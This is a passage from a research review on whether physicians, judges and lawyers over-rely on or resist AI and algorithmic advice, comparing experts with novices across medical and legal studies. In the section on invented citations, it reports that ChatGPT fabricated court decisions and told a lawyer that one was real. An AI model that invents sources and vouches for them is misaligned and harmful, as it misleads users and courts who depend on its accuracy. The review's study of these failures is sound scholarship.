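Jackson and colleagues argue that expertise mainly affects how readily physicians accept advice. Whether accepting less of it helps them depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI. If an AI is right 85% of the time, a junior who is right 60% of the time would gain by adopting all of its answers, while a specialist who is right 90% of the time would lose. Performance results can therefore differ between studies that pair different physicians with different systems, even if the experts in all of them are equally sceptical.

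Some of the conflict may also come from counting small studies that could not have detected a difference the same way as large ones that show there is hardly any. "Expert" meant many years of practice in some studies and a higher level of training in others.

The review considers the overall pattern somewhat sensible, since the physicians with the least to gain from AI also trust it least. But that pattern describes groups, and Jackson and colleagues conclude that individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Only 13 of the 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately. The review cites two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice, though one study's results are less straightforward than that.

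### The same X-ray advice for radiologists and other physicians

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) sent eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but half of the participants read that they came from an AI called CHEST-AI and the other half that they came from an experienced radiologist.

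The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it carried the AI label, on a seven-point scale that combined agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the source again. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The label had no detectable effect on either group's diagnoses. The radiologists therefore expressed algorithm aversion but did not act on it. The estate agents in the 1987 experiment showed a similar mismatch when they denied an influence that was evident in their valuations.

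The effect of wrong advice is harder to interpret. Radiologists scored 40 percentage points higher after right advice than after wrong advice, and the other physicians scored 38 points higher. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if the physician agreed with right advice or disagreed with wrong advice, even if the physician's alternative diagnosis was also mistaken. Under that rule, someone who agrees with everything scores 100% after right advice and 0% after wrong advice. The gap between the two scores therefore measures how inclined physicians are to agree, not how well they tell good advice from bad, so the similar gaps don't show that expertise gave no protection.

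Everyone in the study received exactly two wrong suggestions. Among the radiologists, 27.5% accepted both and 28.3% rejected both, so the group rejected about half of the wrong suggestions. Among the other physicians, 41.7% accepted both and 17.3% rejected both, so they rejected about 38%. Adding the 40-point and 38-point gaps to these rejection rates gives roughly how often each group accepted right advice.

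| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| Difference | 40 points | 13 points |

Both groups accepted about 70% of the advice, averaged over the two kinds, so the radiologists were no harder to persuade. But they were much better at accepting the right suggestions and rejecting the wrong ones. Their expertise helped a good deal by the most demanding of the three standards of protection, although they still accepted half of the wrong advice.

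Nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so the experiment cannot show how many of those acceptances were negative consultations. It also cannot show whether the radiologists spotted flaws in the advice or already knew the answers. The cases where wrong advice did the most damage included two with disease in areas that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. A plausible suggestion may have stopped physicians from searching there, just as the AI's failure to flag cancers may have stopped the screening readers who missed them from looking further.

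The radiologists were also fairly junior, with a mean of seven years' experience. In a later X-ray study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians without specialist training benefited from correct AI advice that came with an explanation. That fits the 2021 figures, in which non-specialists rejected about a quarter of the correct suggestions and so had more to gain.

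### Faulty AI in skin cancer diagnosis

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 participants, including 169 qualified dermatologists, 77 dermatology trainees and 38 general practitioners, to choose among seven diagnoses for each image of a pigmented skin lesion. They recorded this first answer, then showed participants the probability that an AI gave each diagnosis and let them change their answer. When the AI worked normally, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

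The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses and the experts 14.7%. Tschandl and colleagues inferred confidence from how quickly participants answered. When experts disagreed with the AI's first choice, they switched in 30% of cases if they were confident and in 54% if they were not. The AI improved experts' accuracy by 13 points when they were unsure and not at all when they were confident, because their confident answers were usually right. The least experienced participants tended to switch to the AI's diagnosis even when they were confident.

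The researchers also tested 155 of the participants with a faulty version of the AI. Whenever the AI had favoured the correct diagnosis, they swapped the probabilities so that it favoured a random wrong one. The same people had gained a median of 9.5% in accuracy with the normal AI but lost 6.3% with the faulty one. All five experience groups were vulnerable, including people with more than ten years' practice. However, that group had only 14 people, so the experiment provides little information about whether long experience reduced the loss.

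Later research on skin lesions has confirmed that less skilled clinicians gain more from good AI. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a trial with 41 clinicians in which accuracy rose by 17 points for those with low competence, 12 points for those with medium competence and six points for those with high competence. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5%, but expert dermatologists' only from 84.2% to 86.3%. The generalists' specificity fell by 6.3 points, which means more false alarms, while the dermatologists' held steady or improved. The generalists may have followed the AI into some of its errors, or they may just have become quicker to suspect cancer.

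The finding that wrong advice sways experts has held up less well. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience to judge 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. They told the dermatologists that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 lesions. The dermatologists kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases (85.6%) where wrong advice contradicted a correct first judgement. They corrected only 139 of the 1,384 incorrect first judgements (10.0%) that right advice contradicted. Their overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point with the advice.

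These dermatologists abandoned few correct answers, but advice had little influence on them in general. Their average weight of advice was only about 0.1. The scoring may slightly understate that influence, because a move towards the right answer counted only if it crossed a cut-off, as with the pathologists' 25% threshold.

Experience made only a small difference within this group. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less, and the lower trust associated with 20 extra years of practice would reduce the weight of advice by about 0.02. Dermatologists with more than five years in the specialty and those with five years or fewer benefited equally from the AI. The contrast with the earlier study is therefore probably due more to how each study's participants regarded the AI, or to the design of the tasks, than to seniority.

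### Right answers abandoned after wrong advice

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) compared 259 medical students and primary care physicians in Sweden on the measure that comes closest to counting negative consultations. Participants looked at 21 images of children's eardrums and decided whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it, or showed an acute infection. Immediately afterwards they went through the same images in a different order, this time with diagnoses from a fictitious AI, which was right on 18 images and wrong on three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

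Hedman and colleagues summarise the harm with an "automation bias" ratio. It covers only the cases in which a participant was right at first and the AI was wrong:

automation bias ratio = right answers abandoned / right answers kept

Across all participants, the ratio of right answers abandoned to right answers kept was 174 / 148, or about 1.2, which means that people gave up about 54% of their right answers. The ratio was 1.4 among students, who gave up about 58%, and 0.9 among physicians with 11 or more years of practice, who gave up about 47%.

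| Experience | Participants | Accuracy on the three images, unaided | Accuracy after wrong advice | Ratio | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 40% | 24% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% | 0.9 | 47% |

Hedman and colleagues treat values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people, and they write that the most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". But in their own data, the most experienced group's accuracy on the three images fell by 20 points, slightly more than the students' 18. The students started with lower accuracy, so they lost a larger share of it, about half compared with about a third for the most experienced physicians.

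Even that advantage is uncertain. Thirty-four physicians judged three images each, so their ratio of 0.9 is based on about 57 correct first answers, and the students' 1.4 on about 77. An 11-point difference between groups this small could easily be due to chance, though the steady decline across all four groups makes a real trend somewhat more likely.

Some of the changes had nothing to do with the AI. Participants also abandoned 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them, which roughly shows how often people change their minds when they see an image twice. That baseline was probably higher for the three images with wrong advice, because they were harder (unaided accuracy was 41%, compared with 67% on the rest). Still, ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 9% and 54%.

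The experienced physicians also corrected more of their errors when the AI was right, about 60% compared with about 48% for the students. They were therefore more likely than the students both to accept correct advice and to reject incorrect advice. The dermatologists, by contrast, kept nearly all of their answers, right or wrong.

Experience seemed to give much stronger protection in a study of autism, but the study covered very few decisions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians the records of four children each and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation. Eleven of the clinicians had completed their medical training. For two of the four children, software underlined behaviours relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis.

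When the suggestion was wrong, the trainees made the right decision in none of four cases and the trained clinicians in four of six. When it was right, the trainees were correct in 11 of 16 cases and the trained clinicians in nine of 16. Without the software, the two groups had performed almost equally well (65% and 68%), so differences in baseline performance do not explain the contrast. Leroy and colleagues suggest that expertise suppresses automation bias but also leads clinicians to overlook valid suggestions.

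The interaction between training and the quality of the advice was statistically significant, but ten decisions about two children are weak evidence. The researchers had also accidentally left the correct answer in one of the two records, in a sentence stating that the child had autism. With the software's wrong suggestion, neither of the two trainees who read that record got it right, and two of the four trained clinicians did. Without the software, three of four trainees got it right and neither of the two trained clinicians did. Even trained clinicians missed an answer stated in the record, so results from groups this small mostly reflect how much individual decisions vary.

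### When the category is right but the treatment is wrong

AI may influence a physician's diagnosis differently from the decision about what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written descriptions of breast cases. For each case, the residents made a diagnostic assessment by assigning a BI-RADS category, and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or annual screening. ChatGPT had generated the descriptions, and two radiologists had checked them. Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

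Every case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was right in one version and badly wrong in the other. Each resident saw only one version of each case. The early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a right estimate and 45.3% of those with a wrong one. The advanced residents' figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. Training level was the only factor that predicted who followed the wrong estimates.

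This is a striking advantage for people with only a few more years of experience. But the study had no unaided condition, so some of the early-stage residents' 32-point gap may come from the right estimates helping them. In malignant cases with a right estimate, these residents chose the right next step 92% of the time but the right category only 44% of the time. Apparently they took the next step from the AI's estimate without working out the category.

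Residents also sometimes chose a next step that fitted the AI's error despite assigning the right category. They did so in 18 of the 93 cases (19.4%) that they categorized correctly with wrong estimates on screen. Atman and colleagues say the residents altered their decisions, but no resident recorded a decision before seeing the estimate.

Atman and colleagues also report that residents chose the wrong category but the right next step in only 4.3% of evaluations, and conclude that AI influences actions more than classifications. Their totals cast doubt on both the figure and the conclusion. Residents chose the right next step in 101 cases with wrong estimates, and they also had the right category in at most 75 of these. They therefore had the wrong category but the right next step in at least 26 cases, or 17% of the 150 evaluations. In other cases, they had the right category but the wrong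 next step.

One reason is that they answer different questions. Residents can assign a category by matching the described findings to a standard definition. To decide on a biopsy, they must also weigh the harm of a missed cancer against the harm of an unnecessary procedure. A biopsy is worthwhile when

probability of cancer × harm of a missed cancer > probability of no cancer × harm of an unnecessary biopsy

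Suppose a resident considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the probability of cancer is above 1/21, or about 5%. The resident reads the findings, thinks there is a 2% chance of cancer, and assigns a benign category. An AI estimate of 60% then raises the resident's estimate to 8%. The resident has moved only 6 of the 58 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, a weight of advice of about 0.1, and the findings still match the benign definition. But 8% is above the threshold, so the resident now has a reason to order a biopsy. When the threshold for action is low, a small amount of anchoring can change what a physician does even if the physician still describes the findings the same way.

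The same reasoning cannot explain why residents would do too little. If they think a lesion has a 70% chance of being malignant and the AI puts it at 10%, the risk stays above the 5% threshold even if they adopt the AI's figure. Yet in malignant cases where the AI's estimate was wrong, early-stage residents chose the right next step only 48% of the time. Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees delegate some responsibility for the decision to the AI and are reassured by its estimate. Responsibility can also lead people to do more, as when readers in the brain-scan experiment felt legally obliged to follow up marks they doubted.

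Doubting the estimate did not always help. On a five-point scale, the early-stage residents' median confidence was 3 in the wrong estimates and 4 in the right ones, so they did doubt the wrong ones somewhat. For the advanced residents, the medians were 1 and 5. These were all trainees reading text, so the experiment does not show how qualified radiologists would behave with real images.

### Doses at the bedside and advice from a chatbot

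Treatment decisions in intensive care often have no agreed correct answer, which makes it harder to say what counts as wrong advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) therefore used doses so extreme that most specialists would consider them unsafe. They put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, patient charts and a researcher who played the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, which were safe for four patients and unsafe for two, and could revise their own.

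The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out automatically, and would either stop or ask a senior colleague about 92%. This is much better than most of the results for diagnosis, but the errors were unusually blatant, and being asked whether they would stop a recommendation may have made the physicians more cautious. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, physicians would at these rates stop about eight of the ten unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with about 287 of the 990 safe ones.

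Physicians with under five years in intensive care stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and those with more stopped 83%, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. The less experienced group asked for a second opinion far more often, 70% of the time compared with 28%. Once those requests are counted, both groups let through about the same small share of unsafe advice. Less experienced physicians may be able to compensate by knowing when to ask for help, provided that someone is available who does not simply defer to the AI as well. The nurse persuaded only two physicians to accept an unsafe recommendation, both from the less experienced group.

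Physicians can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. They changed a dose in 46% of all cases after seeing the AI's advice. Festor and colleagues calculated the weight of advice and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. The same weight does more harm when the advice is extreme. Suppose a physician would give 10 units of a drug and puts a weight of 0.2 on the AI's figure. If the AI recommends 15 units, the dose rises to 11. If it recommends 60, the dose rises to 20, even if the physician considers 60 dangerous and would have stopped the machine from giving it.

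The average dose of the blood-pressure drug shifted more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but the average fluid dose shifted less. In scenarios where unsafe advice had a marked influence, the effect seemed to disappear once the researchers excluded the physicians who had asked for senior help. The physicians who moved towards the unsafe dose were therefore mostly those who knew they were unsure.

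The 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data looked at the AI's screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, but they did not spend significantly more time on its explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. They seem to have compared the recommendation with what they already believed. That works well for a dose that any specialist would find absurd, but it would be less useful for a dose that was plausible in general and wrong for the particular patient.

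Chatbots instead give advice as an argument that the physician can question. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor describing symptoms of a possible heart problem, then answered four questions about the patient's risk and treatment. After each answer, they either read a prepared response from OpenAI's GPT-4 or asked it questions themselves, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

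Goh and colleagues conclude that physicians are willing to revise their decisions instead of anchoring on their first answers. Physicians' answers improved greatly after they used GPT-4, especially on the first question, where only 12% had initially chosen the correct answer, sending the patient to the emergency department. But the trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, and it did not compare physicians by experience. It shows that physicians will follow a chatbot's correct advice, but it did not test whether they would resist wrong advice.

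The researchers happened to get a realistic example of wrong advice when they gave ChatGPT the same case again in May 2024. It sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department, the same mistake that 62% of the physicians had made on their own. This advice would have confirmed their error, a harm that is not included in a count of negative consultations.

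## How do judges and lawyers respond to algorithmic recommendations?

Judges anchor on irrelevant numbers in experiments, but in real courts they often reject algorithmic recommendations. These findings are compatible because a judge can move part of the way towards a recommendation and still reject it, as intensive care physicians did with unsafe doses. Judges' decisions are harder to evaluate than physicians', though, because the law lets judges pursue goals other than accurate prediction, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

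### Anchoring without AI

Prosecutors often demand a particular sentence before the judge chooses one. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which judges considered a demand of either 34 or 12 months for the same crime, made by a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer. Dividing that difference by the 22-month gap between the demands gives an anchoring index of about 36%, the same as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment and slightly below the estate agents' 41%.

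The same three psychologists tested even less informative numbers in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). Legal professionals' sentences shifted towards a sentencing demand even when it came from an irrelevant source, when they knew it was random, and when they had produced it themselves by throwing dice. In Kahneman's retelling, the dice were loaded to give a total of 3 or 9. Participants who rolled a 3 proposed an average of five months for a shoplifter, compared with eight months for those who rolled a 9, an anchoring index of 50%. Expertise and experience did not reduce the effect, although each study had only a few dozen participants and could have missed a modest benefit.

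American judges show similar effects with sums of money. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges. Some first ruled on a meritless motion to dismiss an injury claim for falling short of the court's $75,000 minimum. They then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had seen no such motion. The irrelevant figure pulled the average award about 31% of the way towards $75,000. *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) reports an experiment with 563 judges in which even a street address influenced the numbers they gave.

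These experiments show that judicial experience does not make people immune to anchors. They cannot show whether better judges resist anchors more, because there is no agreed correct sentence or award for pain against which to measure skill. They also focus on one number, whereas a real case usually contains several. A research synthesis summarised in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* found that anchoring seems weaker when several prominent numbers are present, so a risk score might have less influence in a real case than a single figure has in an experiment.

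### A randomised trial of a risk score

Many American courts use tools that give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Most of these tools are simpler than the AI in the medical experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, that most use traditional statistical formulas, not machine learning. The widely used Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for age and criminal history.

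Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this tool in a randomised trial. At a defendant's first hearing, a judge could accept a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or demand cash bail. The judge saw the tool's score and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial.

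| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with it overall | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Chose a signature bond when it favoured cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Chose cash bail when it favoured a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

In the trial, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when it was hidden. Seeing the recommendation therefore reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about a fifth, so the judge gave it some weight, but not much. Most of the agreement would have occurred without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report in their review that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but that is the rate for cases in which it was hidden.

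To find out whether the recommendation improved decisions, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes. If a judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done after a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved without it. The total is

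errors = people given a signature bond who misbehaved + (everyone who would have behaved − people given a signature bond who behaved)

Nobody knows how many people would have behaved if released, but randomly assigning which cases come with a recommendation makes that share about the same in both groups. The share therefore cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. This lets them tell whether the recommendation reduced errors without knowing how many errors the judge made.

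Seeing the algorithm's recommendations did not detectably reduce the judge's mistakes, and the judge did not clearly get better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Following every recommendation would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

These are interim results from one county, where the same judge decided cases with and without the score. The judge may have learned the score's logic from the cases that included it and applied that logic to the others, which would make the score's influence look smaller. Larger effects in opposite directions can also average out to a small one. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient with women regardless of their risk, and stricter with men it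 rated as risky.

### Judges who override the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a larger study of bail, found that most judges made worse choices than the algorithm when they overrode it. The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, close to the rates of 48% and 11% in Dane County.

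The judges took the algorithm's recommendations into account. The share of defendants released dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the risk score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

A judge may override an algorithm because they prefer to release more people, rather than because they predict badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the researchers could use those judges' cases to estimate how the defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved.

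By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

The judges apparently detained defendants who were less risky than the ones they released. They released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% misbehaved. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% would have misbehaved if the judges had released everyone. In a group of 100 defendants, about 13.2 of the 83 released misbehaved, so only about 1.5 of the 17 detained, or 9%, would have done so. That figure is rough, since the estimate for all defendants has a standard error of one point. Adding a point to it would raise the 9% to about 15%, which is still no higher than the rate among released defendants.

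The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The differences between judges were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between performance in earlier and later cases, so they reflect skill and not just luck. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted this skill. Only a past career in law enforcement did, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the better group. With 62 judges and noisy estimates, the study could have missed a moderate benefit of experience. But experience on the bench offers little of the feedback that builds skill, because a judge who detains a harmless person never learns that the person was harmless.

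Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court could not have told them apart by counting overrides. They also overrode it for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, and detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges placed more importance on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

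The study did not test judges without the algorithm, so it does not show whether they would have done better or worse on their own. It also appears to contradict the Dane County trial, where the score alone did worse than the judge. Differences in how the studies made the comparison may explain much of the conflict. The Dane County score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Following a tool that recommends cash bail that often will impose it on more people who don't need it, even if the tool ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed, so they tested only the ranking. A court could therefore have a score that ranks defendants well but still leads to recommendations that are too harsh.

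### When a recommendation changes the decision but not the prediction

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Before the law, judges could already hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law added a recommendation of no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and did not change how risk was calculated.

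The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received no money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law set no recommendation. Judges still departed from the recommendation in about half of cases. To do so, they only had to give a reason over the phone, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The risk levels could have caused some of the increase, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. For defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges would hardly need an algorithm to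 recognise these people as low-risk, so the recommendation must have influenced decisions in some way other than by providing information about risk.

Albright's explanation is that it protected judges from blame. A judge who releases someone without money bail may face criticism if that person commits a crime. If the legislature recommended the release, the judge can share the responsibility. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

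probability of detention × cost of detention < probability of misconduct × blame for misconduct

Suppose a judge sees a 10% chance of misconduct and puts the blame for it at 20 units, so the expected blame is 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a harm of 3 units, so the expected harm is 1.5. The judge sets money bail because the expected blame is greater than the expected harm. If a recommendation reduces the blame to 12 units, the expected blame falls to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant. The judge still thinks the chance of misconduct is 10%, so the recommendation has changed the decision without anchoring the prediction.

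The Kentucky results fit this explanation but also fit others. The recommendation came from a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought the law preferred release. Others may have anchored on the recommended action itself. Albright's analysis makes new information an unlikely cause but does not distinguish among these explanations. Because it measures bail decisions and not later misconduct, it also does not show whether judges who departed from the recommendation made better choices.

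### When a departure may be justified

Sentencing gives judges more room to disagree with a risk score than bail does. In the early 2000s, Virginia began using scores to identify low-risk nonviolent offenders whom courts could divert from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion. Yet the recommendations did have an effect. Offenders whose scores just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

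Heavier sentences for people with high scores offset lighter ones for people with low scores, so overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a different study, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which the recommendations reduced jail time for low-risk offenders. This finding is compatible with no overall change if high-risk offenders received more jail time.

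Many of the departures in Virginia involved young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people seem less culpable. After Virginia introduced the scores, the chance of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest it would have risen by 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

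A judge who gives a lenient sentence to a 19-year-old with a high risk score may fully agree with the prediction. If reoffending is the only measure of success, this looks like algorithm aversion that made the outcome worse. But the judge may have been right if a just sentence depends partly on culpability. The researchers' data cannot establish which standard to use, and neither can the score, because it estimates only risk.

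Judges also departed from the algorithm's recommendations in ways that are harder to defend. In the courts where the scores appeared most influential, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The discretion that let judges apply a principle the algorithm ignored also let them treat defendants unequally.

Judges may have had little to gain from the scores. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's own predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, whereas critics of automation often fear growing dependence. They may have sensibly concluded that the scores were not very useful, or they may have gradually returned to old habits.

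| Setting | How often judges departed from recommendations | Did departures improve outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County bail (Ben-Michael and colleagues) | 24.5% of cases | The judge did better than the score alone, but seeing the score did not help |
| Mid-Atlantic city bail (Angelova and colleagues) | 18% of cases | Usually not; 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
| Kentucky bail (Albright) | Roughly half of recommendations for no money bail | Not measured |
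| Virginia sentencing (Stevenson and Doleac) | More than half of recommendations for diversion | Unclear, because judges also weighed culpability |

### Language models as judges

Language models can draft a legal argument or a whole judgment, so they could influence far more of a lawyer's work than a risk score does. Some recent experiments, however, have tested models as replacements for judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, which was legally irrelevant. Law students in an earlier version of the experiment had done the same, but sympathy influenced the judges.

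People with more experience paid less attention to the rules. This might mean that judges are more prone to irrelevant influences, or that they have learned to use discretion where a rule produces a harsh result. A follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeated a different experiment. In that experiment, judges again paid little attention to the law, but sympathy did not influence them either. Whether sympathy influences judges evidently depends on the case.

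GPT-4o did not advise anyone in these experiments, so they do not measure anchoring, but they do show why it would be difficult to measure. If a judge rejected GPT-4o's answer in the war-crimes appeal, a researcher who believes that judges should strictly follow precedent would record a failure to use good advice, while another might record a justified use of discretion. A fair test of reliance on a model would need questions with answers that lawyers agree on, such as whether a cited decision exists or whether a deadline has passed.

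### Invented citations

Court filings offer a natural test of whether lawyers check AI output, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a cited case is real. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who did the research had practiced for about 30 years. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and accepted its answer that it was.

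In 2025, two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors and later said that members of their staff had used AI tools to help draft them.

These incidents fit the weak form of automation bias, in which the person never checks the AI's output, so expertise has little chance to help. They are not clear examples of anchoring, because the lawyers may have had no earlier view for the AI to change.

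Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court cases involving citations invented by AI. It contains many hundreds of cases, including many filings by people who represented themselves. The lawyers' cases show that a law degree and a professional duty to check do not always prevent unchecked reliance on AI. The database can't be used to estimate how often lawyers rely on AI without checking, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. It also omits invented citations that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody has noticed.

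The missing denominator makes comparisons between lawyers and people representing themselves especially unreliable. Suppose a list contains 600 filings by people representing themselves and 400 by lawyers.

| Invented scenario | AI-assisted filings without a lawyer | Rate on the list | AI-assisted filings by lawyers | Rate on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers use AI more | 100,000 | 0.6% | 400,000 | 0.1% |
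| Lawyers use AI less | 300,000 | 0.2% | 100,000 | 0.4% |

The same list would make lawyers look six times as careful in one scenario and half as careful in the other. Even with accurate totals, the comparison would have problems. A lawyer's brief may contain dozens of citations and a self-represented person's only two, so the lawyer has more chances to include a false one. People without lawyers may also lack access to a good legal database, in which case the comparison measures access as well as expertise. And courts may be more likely to write a public decision about a lawyer's false citation, because they can discipline lawyers for professional misconduct.

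A rising count has the same weakness, because it could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that courts and opponents check more often. To estimate the rate of unchecked reliance, researchers could draw a random sample of filings, check every citation, and ask the filers in confidence whether they had used AI. Comparing lawyers by seniority would require the same information for each group.

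### Over-reliant or resistant?

Judges seem more likely to resist risk scores than to over-rely on them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reach a similar conclusion and find no evidence from courts that judges use the scores as a shortcut. But judges can still rely heavily on other advice. The review describes a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges may prefer advice from a familiar human source.

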